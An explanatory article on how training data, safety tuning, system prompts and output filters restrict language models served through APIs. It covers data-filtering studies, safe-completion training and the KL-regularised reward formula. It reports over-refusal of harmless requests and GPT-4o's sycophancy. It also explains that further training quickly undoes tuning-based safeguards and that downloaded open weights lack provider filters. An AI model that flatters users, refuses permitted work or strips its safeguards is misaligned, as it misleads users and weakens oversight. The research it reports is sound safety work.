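# How training data, safety tuning and system prompts restrict language models accessed through an API

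## Where a deployed model's answers can be restricted

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Most people who use such a model don't run it themselves. A provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, runs the model on its own computers and offers it through a chat app, such as ChatGPT, and through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A developer is a person or company that builds a product on the API, and end users are the people who use that product.

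A model accessed through an API sometimes gives no answer, or only part of one, and the cause can lie in any of four layers of restriction. The first is the training data, which may have lacked the information. The second is safety tuning, through which the provider may have trained the model to decline that sort of request. The third is the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, which may rule out the subject. The fourth consists of filters, which are separate programs that may block the request or the answer, and access rules, which determine which customers may use what.

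### The path of one request

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an AI assistant on its website, and a customer asks which flu strains this winter's vaccine protects against. The question is harmless, and pharmacists answer it every autumn.

The pharmacy's program sends the question with the name of a model and its own instructions, for instance to be brief and keep to the shop's services. In an example from OpenAI's guide to text generation, the instruction is "Talk like a pirate" and the question is whether semicolons are optional in JavaScript. Each message has a role. A developer message holds the application's rules, a user message holds what the end user typed, and an assistant message holds what the model wrote earlier. The guide compares the developer message to a function in a program and the user message to the function's arguments. Instructions sent in the API's `instructions` field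 apply to one request only, so the pharmacy's program has to send them again with the next question.

Instructions placed before the conversation are usually called the system prompt. OpenAI has separate roles for "system" and "developer" messages, but both contain such instructions. OpenAI also writes a system prompt for ChatGPT.

A separate classifier, called a filter, may inspect a request and block it before it reaches the model. According to Google's guide to blocked responses, when the filter blocks a prompt to a Gemini model, the model never receives it, and the program gets back a field explaining the block instead of a candidate answer.

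If the request gets through, it reaches a model that has already been trained in two stages, pretraining and tuning. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token across a vast body of text. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing a document but has not yet been trained to follow or decline instructions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tuning stage. OpenAI first trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then has the model write its own responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Safety is one of the scoring criteria. Safety tuning is the part of this stage that teaches a model which requests to decline or answer only in part.

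Both stages affect the model only through its weights, the billions of numbers that turn input text into output text. Most providers keep the weights of their best models private, but OpenAI has published some, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows how much the weights alone can restrict a model's answers. OpenAI removed harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining text, which ends at June 2024. Later training taught the models to refuse a wide range of content, such as illicit advice, and to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks conflicting instructions by source, with system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool. The system prompt is only text, and without this training nothing in particular would make a model follow it over the customer's message.

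The model then writes its answer, which a second filter may inspect. When Google's filter blocks a finished response, the program receives a stop code and an empty answer field. Many products stream text while the model is still writing, so a block can cut the answer off mid-sentence. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat such a fragment as incomplete and discard it.

### The same path in symbols

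Write s for the system prompt, x for the conversation so far, θ for the weights and y for the answer. The model draws its answer from a probability distribution:

y ~ p_θ(y | s, x)

Pretraining data and tuning set θ. The request supplies s and x. Now let f_in(s, x) equal 1 if the input filter passes the request and 0 if it blocks it, and let f_out(s, x, y) do the same for the answer. The probability that a particular answer reaches the end user is then

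P(y released) = f_in(s, x) · p_θ(y | s, x) · f_out(s, x, y)

Because the answer is drawn at random, the model may write a refusal on one attempt and answer the same question on the next. If refusals hold 5% of the probability for the flu question, about one in twenty customers who ask it will be refused, and the rest will be told the strains. A developer who tries the question once therefore learns little about how the model usually responds.

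The terms are also multiplied, so if any one of them is zero, the product is zero. The pharmacy can write a system prompt that encourages the model to answer questions about viruses, and this may well raise the probability of a good answer, but either filter can still block it.

The filters also take s and x as inputs, not just the customer's last message. One of Anthropic's filter categories covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, and the company warns that the words that trigger the filter may be in a system prompt or tool description that the end user never sees. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* adds that once the filters block a conversation, they will keep blocking it until the developer resets its context.

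Real services are more complicated than two switches. A streaming filter has to classify an answer before it is finished. Some services use another model to rewrite the prompt, so the main model receives an altered x. Others log or flag a request but still let it through. The formula still separates what the model writes from what the service releases, the distinction that matters most in practice.

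### The four layers compared

| Layer | Where it sits | Who can change it | How fast a change takes effect | Does it bind a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Weights | The provider | With the next model, after a new training run | Yes, though the user can supply missing facts or train further |
| Safety tuning | Weights | The provider; for open weights, anyone able to retrain them | After more training, testing and a rollout | Yes, until someone retrains the copy |
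| System prompt | Context | The developer on the API; the provider in its own app | With the next request | No; whoever runs the copy writes the prompt |
| Filters and access rules | Outside the model | The provider; the developer for some settings | As soon as the service applies the new setting, with no retraining | No; whoever runs the copy must add filters |

An episode at OpenAI in April 2025 shows the difference in speed. An update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the behaviour. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI already had that model, and tuning and testing a new one would have taken longer. Pretraining is slower and more expensive still. The run for gpt-oss-120b used 2.1 million hours of processor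 time on Nvidia's H100 chips. The fault in ChatGPT was flattery rather than refusal, but both come from the same tuning, so the timings should also apply to refusals.

A developer can also keep the weights fixed by pinning a product to a dated snapshot of a model. OpenAI recommends this because different snapshots in one family can respond differently to the same prompt. Pinning does not by itself fix the filters. Google separately promises in *Safety and content filters* not to update the adjustable filters for a model version it has already released.

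The last column of the table concerns open weights, which anyone may download, run and retrain. A downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b comes with its June 2024 cutoff and its trained refusals, but without the filters that OpenAI runs around its API. OpenAI warns in the model card that some developers will have to build extra safeguards to match those filters. OpenAI also can't withdraw a downloaded copy or add protections to it later.

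### Why filters need a place of their own

A filter can stop a response from reaching the customer after the model has written it. Common accounts of how companies control language models omit this step and cover only the data, the tuning and the prompt, which together determine p_θ(y | s, x) and so everything the model writes. Google describes its filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour, and when a filter blocks a response it gives the model no feedback. The model may have listed this winter's flu strains correctly while the customer sees an error message, and studying the model's training would not explain why.

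Providers treat the model's behaviour as one safeguard among several. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should act, acknowledges that model behaviour alone cannot deal with every risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, likewise separates safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external monitoring and control during deployment.

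Where a restriction is applied matters to developers because they can change some restrictions but not others. End users can reasonably see them all as one company's policy. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes blocking thresholds that developers can set for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, as well as built-in protections against severe harms that they cannot turn off. Access rules also determine which settings a developer can change. For example, one Google setting, which turns off automatic blocking but still returns the harm scores, is not available to every customer. Developers cannot adjust safety tuning through a setting in the API request.

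People have sorted controls by stage for several years. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists four techniques: editing the pretraining data, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and "prompt and output controls". These differ from the four layers in the table because two are kinds of tuning, the prompt controls are mostly filters on what users type, and the system prompt has no separate entry. Anderson's *Guardrails on Large Language Models, Part 4*, an introduction for general readers from the early days of ChatGPT, is closer to the table, with pretraining data, fine-tuning, prompt design and content moderation. Anderson also noticed that people used "content moderation" for refusals that came from fine-tuning, and people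 still confuse the two.

The CSET primer, published in December 2023, is now outdated. Its leading example is GPT-4, and it predates the filters described above that name the policy area behind a block and can pass the request to another model. Its remark that the techniques were "more like sledgehammers than scalpels" holds up better than its list of them, since filters still flag harmless biology requests.

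### Not knowing, declining and blocking

The pharmacy's customer can fail to get the flu strains in three quite different ways.

A model may lack the information needed to answer a question. If its training text ends in June 2024, for example, that text contains nothing about the vaccine for the winter of 2026. Its answer may state that the information is missing, or it may fluently name the strains from an earlier winter because, as Ji and colleagues point out, language models have no built-in way to check whether their output is correct. Permission to answer won't help, since no rule is blocking the answer. A pharmacy using the model can supply the information by pasting this year's vaccine leaflet into the prompt or connecting a search tool. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to use a browsing tool partly for this purpose.

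In another case, the model has the leaflet in its context but declines to answer. The pharmacy's system prompt may confine it to opening hours and prescriptions, or tuning may have made it so cautious about anything medical that it tells the customer to ask a doctor. The pharmacy can rewrite its prompt in a minute. It cannot retrain the provider's model, but some tuned caution is only a default. In explaining its approach to the *Model Spec*, OpenAI separates a small set of hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from a larger set of defaults, which a clear instruction can often change. A question about vaccine strains falls well outside the hard rules.

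In the remaining case, the service's filter for biological harm detects the mention of virus strains and blocks the request, possibly before the model has written anything. The flu question is an invented example and may never trigger a real filter, but Anthropic states that beneficial work in the life sciences can trigger its "bio" category. Here the pharmacy's developer can set up a fallback, which sends the blocked request to another model. That model may be able to answer it because Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model.

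The word "refusal" covers both a model declining a request and a filter blocking it, and a refusal of a harmless request is a false refusal. Anthropic's API uses the word more narrowly. When a filter blocks a request, the response carries the label `stop_reason: "refusal"` and usually a category such as "bio". When the model itself declines, the response is ordinary text, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Neither counts as an error, so a developer who monitors only error rates will miss both. Counting only the label will miss every refusal the model wrote itself. The API does return an error, with code 400, when a request fails its input checks.

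A model may be unable to answer because its training data lacked the information, which is different from refusing. A provider can cause this deliberately. OpenAI, for example, removed hazardous biosecurity text before training the gpt-oss models to try to reduce the amount of hazardous information they would have to withhold.

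## Restriction by training data

A model's training data can omit a subject or cover it one-sidedly. Some of these gaps are deliberate, and others are accidental, resulting from who publishes on the web and in which language. An accidental gap often leads to a one-sided answer rather than no answer. This is harder to notice because the end user gets a fluent reply, with no sign that the training data also contained a different answer.

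### From a corpus to a default answer

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant whether to have the flu vaccine in September or wait until October, and suppose that 90% of the text the model saw on this question recommends October and 10% recommends September. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token and incurs a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it gives October probability p and September 1 − p, the average penalty is

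L(p) = −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

The penalty is smallest where its derivative, −0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p), equals zero, which happens at p = 0.9. A model that gave October a probability of 99% would have an average penalty of 0.47 instead of 0.33, because its penalty would be so large in the one case in ten where September came next. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the proportions in the text.

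The answers customers get also depend on how the service picks each token. If it samples from the probabilities, about 90 customers in 100 will get October and 10 will get September. If it always picks the most likely token, all 100 will get October, and the view found in a tenth of the text disappears. Some APIs offer a setting between these two, called temperature (T), which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At T = 0.5, the odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and October gets 98.8%. A developer who lowers the temperature to make a product more consistent therefore also makes minority answers rarer.

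The proportions in training data measure amounts of text, not numbers of people or experts. If nine websites copy one leaflet, the leaflet counts nine times unless somebody removes the copies. Corpora contain many copies. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles from a widely used set of web crawls and found that 58 million would remain after removing duplicates across the whole set.

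Real models don't reproduce proportions this neatly, since they generalise from similar passages and then go through tuning. In an early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models and found that one tuned OpenAI model gave Joe Biden an approval rate above 99%. Tuning had made the model almost always give the same answer to a question that divided the public, much as always picking the most likely token would.

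### Language and country

The wording of a prompt determines which training text is relevant to it. A question in Chinese resembles Chinese documents more than English ones, so the answer draws more heavily on what the model learned from Chinese documents. If a government controls much of what is published in a language, the government's phrasing will be common in the training data and therefore likely to appear in answers to questions in that language.

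Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested this idea in six studies. They first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that shared long runs of words with state-coordinated news. They took this news from newspaper articles based on government scripts and from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese documents and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents containing keywords that name political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would not remove most of this material.

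To test whether such text in a corpus changes a model's answers, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of the remaining web text. All three sets made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer in Chinese than the original model almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country. The random sample may have had an effect because people who write in Chinese write more favourably about China on average. That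 seems to explain part of the scripted news's effect, but not all of it.

The evidence for commercial models is less direct because companies keep their training data secret. When Waight and colleagues gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated news, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included them. Nine research assistants then compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, with the answers translated into one language and unlabelled. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party produced the same pattern.

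The last of the six studies covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models' answers favoured the government more in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and companies may also tune their models more thoroughly in some languages than in others. The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, so Messing, a co-author, reran them in 2026 with current models. Press freedom and pro-government slant were still strongly correlated, at −0.89 across 38 countries. The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases. DeepSeek V4 Pro favoured China in both languages, although slant in Chinese models can also come from government-mandated censorship, which *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes from bias in the data.

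Languages with little text on the web are more exposed to state media. Li and colleagues counted pages from state media sites, which include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. These sites account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the crawls and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, mostly from controlled outlets in both languages. They also account for 7.7% of the pages in Norwegian Nynorsk, but all of those come from independent broadcasters, so a high share does not necessarily indicate propaganda. The figure for Chinese is 0.2%, compared with 1.64% in CulturaX. It is lower apparently mainly because Li and colleagues counted only the outlets' own sites, while most of the matching text in CulturaX was on other sites.

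In the study's data, the share of English state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. But state media of every kind made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. The final jump in the controlled share came mostly from independent publishers blocking web crawlers, which gave the remaining articles more weight in training data.

### Politics and period

English text can lean one way politically even though no single government dominates it on most political questions. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the non-overlapping training corpora of three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia). They used other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning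 documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the corpus. The true ratios may be higher, because the labelling missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

The researchers then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements, collecting 2,160 answers to each, and compared the models' positions on eight issues with the positions in their training data. The average correlation was 0.88. In OLMo 3's base model, the correlation was already above 0.9 before tuning, which can add its own slant. However, each correlation is based on only eight points, and Ceron and colleagues say clearly that it does not establish cause. To test for cause, researchers would need to train the same model on a rebalanced corpus and see whether its positions changed. The extra pretraining on Chinese news comes closest to such a test.

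Politics, language and the provider's home country are hard to separate in practice. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a provider's region affects its choice of training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies. For instance, YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, so Russian texts may well influence it more than they influence a model such as Claude, which supports many more languages.

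A training corpus also contains little text about the last few months before its cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Health authorities choose the strains for a flu vaccine well before the winter, so the training data for a model with this cutoff may include a few pages about the strains for 2026–27 and thousands about earlier ones. If the model's answer reflects those proportions, it will name an earlier season's strains even though the right ones were in its training data.

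### Removing text on purpose

Developers sometimes filter a corpus to correct a skew. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language web text for this reason. Russian law suppresses some opinions, such as public support for LGBT rights, so the unfiltered text makes the state's view look like a consensus.

Filtering for safety instead aims to stop a model from learning something dangerous at all. OpenAI did this for the gpt-oss models, and other companies have mentioned similar efforts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed these efforts in *Deep Ignorance* and found that none of the companies had given precise details of what it removed or how it judged the result. They therefore ran the experiment openly, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without filtering.

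The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist of technical terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on biology with possible military uses. In the second, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final training stage. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on a total of 550 billion tokens.

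The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They had trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50%. Random guessing would score 25%, but they found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. So they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Filtering brought the score on the rating version down to chance. It also lowered the score on the multiple-choice questions, though by less than Circuit Breaking, a tuning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

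The two-stage filter removed about one document in twelve, but the filtered models showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The effects of filtering also lasted through later training. The researchers trained the finished models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. Safeguards added by tuning usually fail within several hundred steps of such training, but the effect of filtering lasted through all 10,000 steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a tuning-based safeguard, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Tuning is probably easier to undo because it tends to hide knowledge without erasing it, so a little more training exposes it again, while a filtered model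 has to learn the subject from the beginning.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the dangerous topics, expecting this to strengthen the effect. Instead, the documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even wrong biology text helped them guess. The models are small by current standards, and the tests mostly measure recall of facts, which have proved easier to remove than skills.

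### What general skill can replace

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried data removal on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters. The company released it as an open-weight model in October 2026. According to the Reuters report *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model attempts for a score. It kept the material that teaches general coding. The company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

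Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, so outsiders can see the cuts' effect. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and the predecessor, Kimi K3, 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

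The rest of the improvement appears to come from general training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with far more post-training, across hundreds of fields. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program behaves, write code and try again when something fails. Ordinary programming tasks teach all of this, since finding a bug to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. A model trained without security tasks gets less practice at combining these skills, but it still has them. It could not work out the result of a particular virology experiment from general skills, because that depends on a laboratory measurement.

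A second possible reason is that K3.1 Pro is built on K3, so the cuts probably affected only the later training and didn't remove whatever K3 had already learned about security. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the filtering began at the start of pretraining.

Outside tests also suggest that the model remained very capable after the cuts. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the two models on new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. Mythos 5 was among the strongest closed models in June 2026. K3.1 Pro roughly matched it on three ranges, and neither model completed the hardest one.

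Anthropic took a similar step with Claude Opus 5, keeping cybersecurity tasks out of its training. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the company also checks every request to the model and sends those it flags as cybersecurity risks to an older model. If general coding ability carries over to hacking, as it seems to have done in K3.1 Pro, a provider that sells a strong coding model will need such checks no matter what it leaves out of the training data.

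### What lifts this layer

Rewording a question can help when the right text is in the corpus but outnumbered by text that supports a different answer. If the model with the May 2026 cutoff names last winter's flu strains, adding "for the winter of 2026–27" to the question may correct the answer, because the few recent pages match the new wording better than the thousands of old ones do. The same addition will not help a model whose data end in June 2024. Rewording replaces p_θ(y | s, x) with p_θ(y | s, x′) but leaves the weights θ unchanged. If nothing in the training text connects the right strains with that winter, no wording x′ will make them a likely answer, except through a lucky guess or an inference from related facts.

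A skewed default is easier to change. A customer who asks for the case for September will probably get it, because the request makes the tenth of the text that recommends September relevant. The pharmacy can also use the system prompt to tell the model to give both views. But prompting has limits. When Santurkar and colleagues prompted models to answer as members of a particular group, most models' answers moved closer to that group's real opinions, but only modestly, and the groups that the models had represented badly were still represented badly.

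A missing fact has to come from outside the model. The pharmacy can paste a single leaflet into the request, but with thousands of documents it would use retrieval. A program converts the question and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, finds the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds those documents to the request. The model then answers from p_θ(y | s, x, d), where d is the added text, whether it came from a leaflet, a document store or a web search.

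A model can use information supplied in its prompt even if the provider deliberately filtered that information out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and found that their filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. This is a weakness in open-weight models, since anyone can supply the text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider running its own model could connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then need permission to use the database, but the provider would not have to train a separate model.

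Retrieval also introduces the slant of the retrieved documents. Russian state media, for example, write that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media write that Russia annexed it. Li and colleagues asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, after retrieving articles about them. Wikipedia articles improved accuracy in seven of eight settings, while state media reduced it in eight of sixteen and improved it in two. This comparison favours Wikipedia, because an answer counted as accurate if it agreed with Wikipedia. More usefully for developers, the models' answers varied less between languages when they retrieved articles from every country with a claim than when they retrieved only media from the country whose language the question was in. Mixing sources did not make the answers more accurate by the Wikipedia standard. The models tested, which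 include GPT-4o, are old, and newer ones may weigh conflicting sources better.

Further training can change a model's weights, but the amount needed varies greatly. In the Chinese experiment, 6,400 articles were enough to shift a model's slant. In *Deep Ignorance*, 305 million tokens of further training did not give a model the knowledge that filtering had kept out. The numbers are not directly comparable because the experiments used different models and measures, but it makes sense that getting a model to favor one familiar answer over another takes less training than teaching it a subject. A developer using an API can do either only if the provider offers further training. For a fact that changes every winter, the pharmacy can more easily add the new leaflet to the request and replace it the following year.

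## Restriction by safety tuning

Adding the leaflet to the request won't help if safety tuning has taught the model to decline the question. This tuning changes how likely the model is to write each possible response, including a refusal. Unlike filtering the training data, it leaves most of the model's knowledge in place.

### From example refusals to written policies

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples. A provider collects harmful requests, writes a good refusal for each, mixes them with ordinary questions and answers, and trains the model to predict the responses, using the same penalty as in pretraining. This can work with few examples. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary exchanges and only 256 harmful requests with refusals. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, then complied with 2% of the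 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard benchmark.

Providers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scores given to its own responses. Methods differ in where the scores come from. In the original version, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. If the raters usually prefer a polite refusal over a recipe for poison, the reward model will score the refusal higher. But this one score covers safety, accuracy, tone and everything else the raters cared about. For GPT-4, OpenAI developed rule-based rewards, which split the safety policy into clauses and score a response against each one. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges responses against written principles, so the company needs fewer human labels.

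Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can also learn to apply a written policy in those steps. OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models this way and calls the method deliberative alignment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Each training request belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of what a safe answer may contain. OpenAI adds the specification to the request, and a reasoning model writes its reasoning and an answer. Another model, given the same specification, discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the reasoning model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the requests alone.

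The finished model therefore applies rules that appear nowhere in its prompt, so a developer can't find them by reading what the pharmacy's program sends. The examples that teach the model these rules can also come from a different model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a version in which a strong reasoning model writes the reasoning and answers used to train a weaker one.

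### Judging the answer as well as the request

Until GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on what the request suggested about the user's intent. This works well when the intent is obvious, but badly for dual-use requests, which have both harmless and harmful uses. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a technical question about igniting fireworks, which could come from someone preparing a public display or someone building a bomb. The o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded version but refused one that asked for the same facts in more suspicious wording.

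With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, which put the weight on whether the answer is safe. The training examples now show three kinds of response: a full answer, an answer that stays at a general level, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each response gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

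reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a customer, who may be a worried parent, a student or a would-be manufacturer, asks the pharmacy's assistant how people turn a common decongestant into an illegal drug. A working recipe might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0 (all scores here are invented). A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of why pharmacies limit sales of the medicine, without the chemistry, might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training on these rewards would make the explanation the most common response. For a harmless question, a full answer scores high on both helpfulness and safety, so the model would lose most of the reward by refusing.

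OpenAI also rewrote the policy that the safety score is based on. Under its older policy on illicit behaviour, the model refused any request that sought or closely resembled "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. Under the newer one, the test is whether the response would make harm materially easier. The model may now give a broad overview of well-known methods that car thieves use, for example, but not a working guide. Intent still matters. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to somebody else.

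Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, with o3 on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. They collected four responses to each prompt and used a reasoning model to grade them. GPT-5 Thinking's safety score was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. On a separate set of 620 biology prompts, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

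The researchers also asked reviewers, who were not shown OpenAI's policy, to judge responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%, and the rest were ties.

GPT-5 was newer and more capable than o3, so the improvement can't all be attributed to safe-completions. To isolate their effect, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained one in 30%, almost the same gap as before. The difference in safety was smaller, at 90% compared with 87%. The automatic grader rated the safe-completion model safer on dual-use prompts, but about equally safe on malicious prompts and on the biology set. The controlled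 test is therefore stronger evidence for the gain in helpfulness than for the gain in safety.

Part of the measured gain in helpfulness also comes from how the automatic grader scored refusals. On its scale from 1 to 4, a bare refusal got 1 and a refusal with concrete alternatives could get 3. A model that has learned to offer alternatives will score higher on malicious requests for that reason alone. The safe-completion model gained most on these requests, by more than a full point. Human reviewers, who did not use this scale, also preferred the safe-completion model.

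OpenAI still uses the approach. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of a model released in September 2026, uses the rate of safe completions as the main measure of the model's own behaviour. Outside OpenAI, *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

### How a reward changes the probabilities

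In the standard formula for this kind of training, write π_ref(y | x) for the probability that the model gives response y to request x before reinforcement learning, and π(y | x) for the probability afterwards. Here x includes the system prompt. Training looks for the π that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

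KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The KL divergence between the tuned model and the original model is zero when their output distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the model would maximize its reward by always giving the highest-scoring response to a prompt, even if that response scored well only because of a flaw in the reward model.

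The solution is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. For any candidate π, the quantity to maximise equals

β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part is the same for every π. The second part is at most zero, and equals zero only when π equals π*. Physicists and control theorists knew this form of solution well before it came into use for language models, and Dymetman notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

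Suppose the starting model refuses a certain medical question 5% of the time, and the reward for refusing is 3β higher than the reward for answering. The odds of a refusal start at 5 to 95, or about 0.053. The formula multiplies them by e³, or about 20.1, which gives odds of about 1.06 and a refusal probability of 1.06/2.06, or about 51%. With a reward difference of 6β, the probability would be about 95%, and with 10β, about 99.9%.

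By the same arithmetic, refusals would fall from 5% to about 0.3% if answering had the advantage of 3β instead. A modest error in the reward model's scores can therefore determine whether the model refuses half of the customers who ask this question or almost none.

When refusals reach 51%, the combined probability of the answers has fallen from 95% to about 49%. If all the answers receive the same reward, each keeps just over half of its earlier probability, and their relative probabilities stay the same. None falls to zero, because the exponential of any number is positive, so safety tuning reweights answers rather than deleting them. A model that refuses to name the vaccine's strains may still be able to name them.

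Real training only approximates the optimum that this formula describes. The formula also covers only the probabilities of responses, and training could also damage the knowledge stored in the weights. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* nevertheless support the same conclusion, since a little training on unrelated text brought back the knowledge that a tuning-based safeguard had hidden. OpenAI makes a similar assumption when it tests for dangerous abilities. In a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, the company warns that refusals can make a model's scores lower than its actual ability. It therefore counts refusals as correct answers when it calculates an upper bound.

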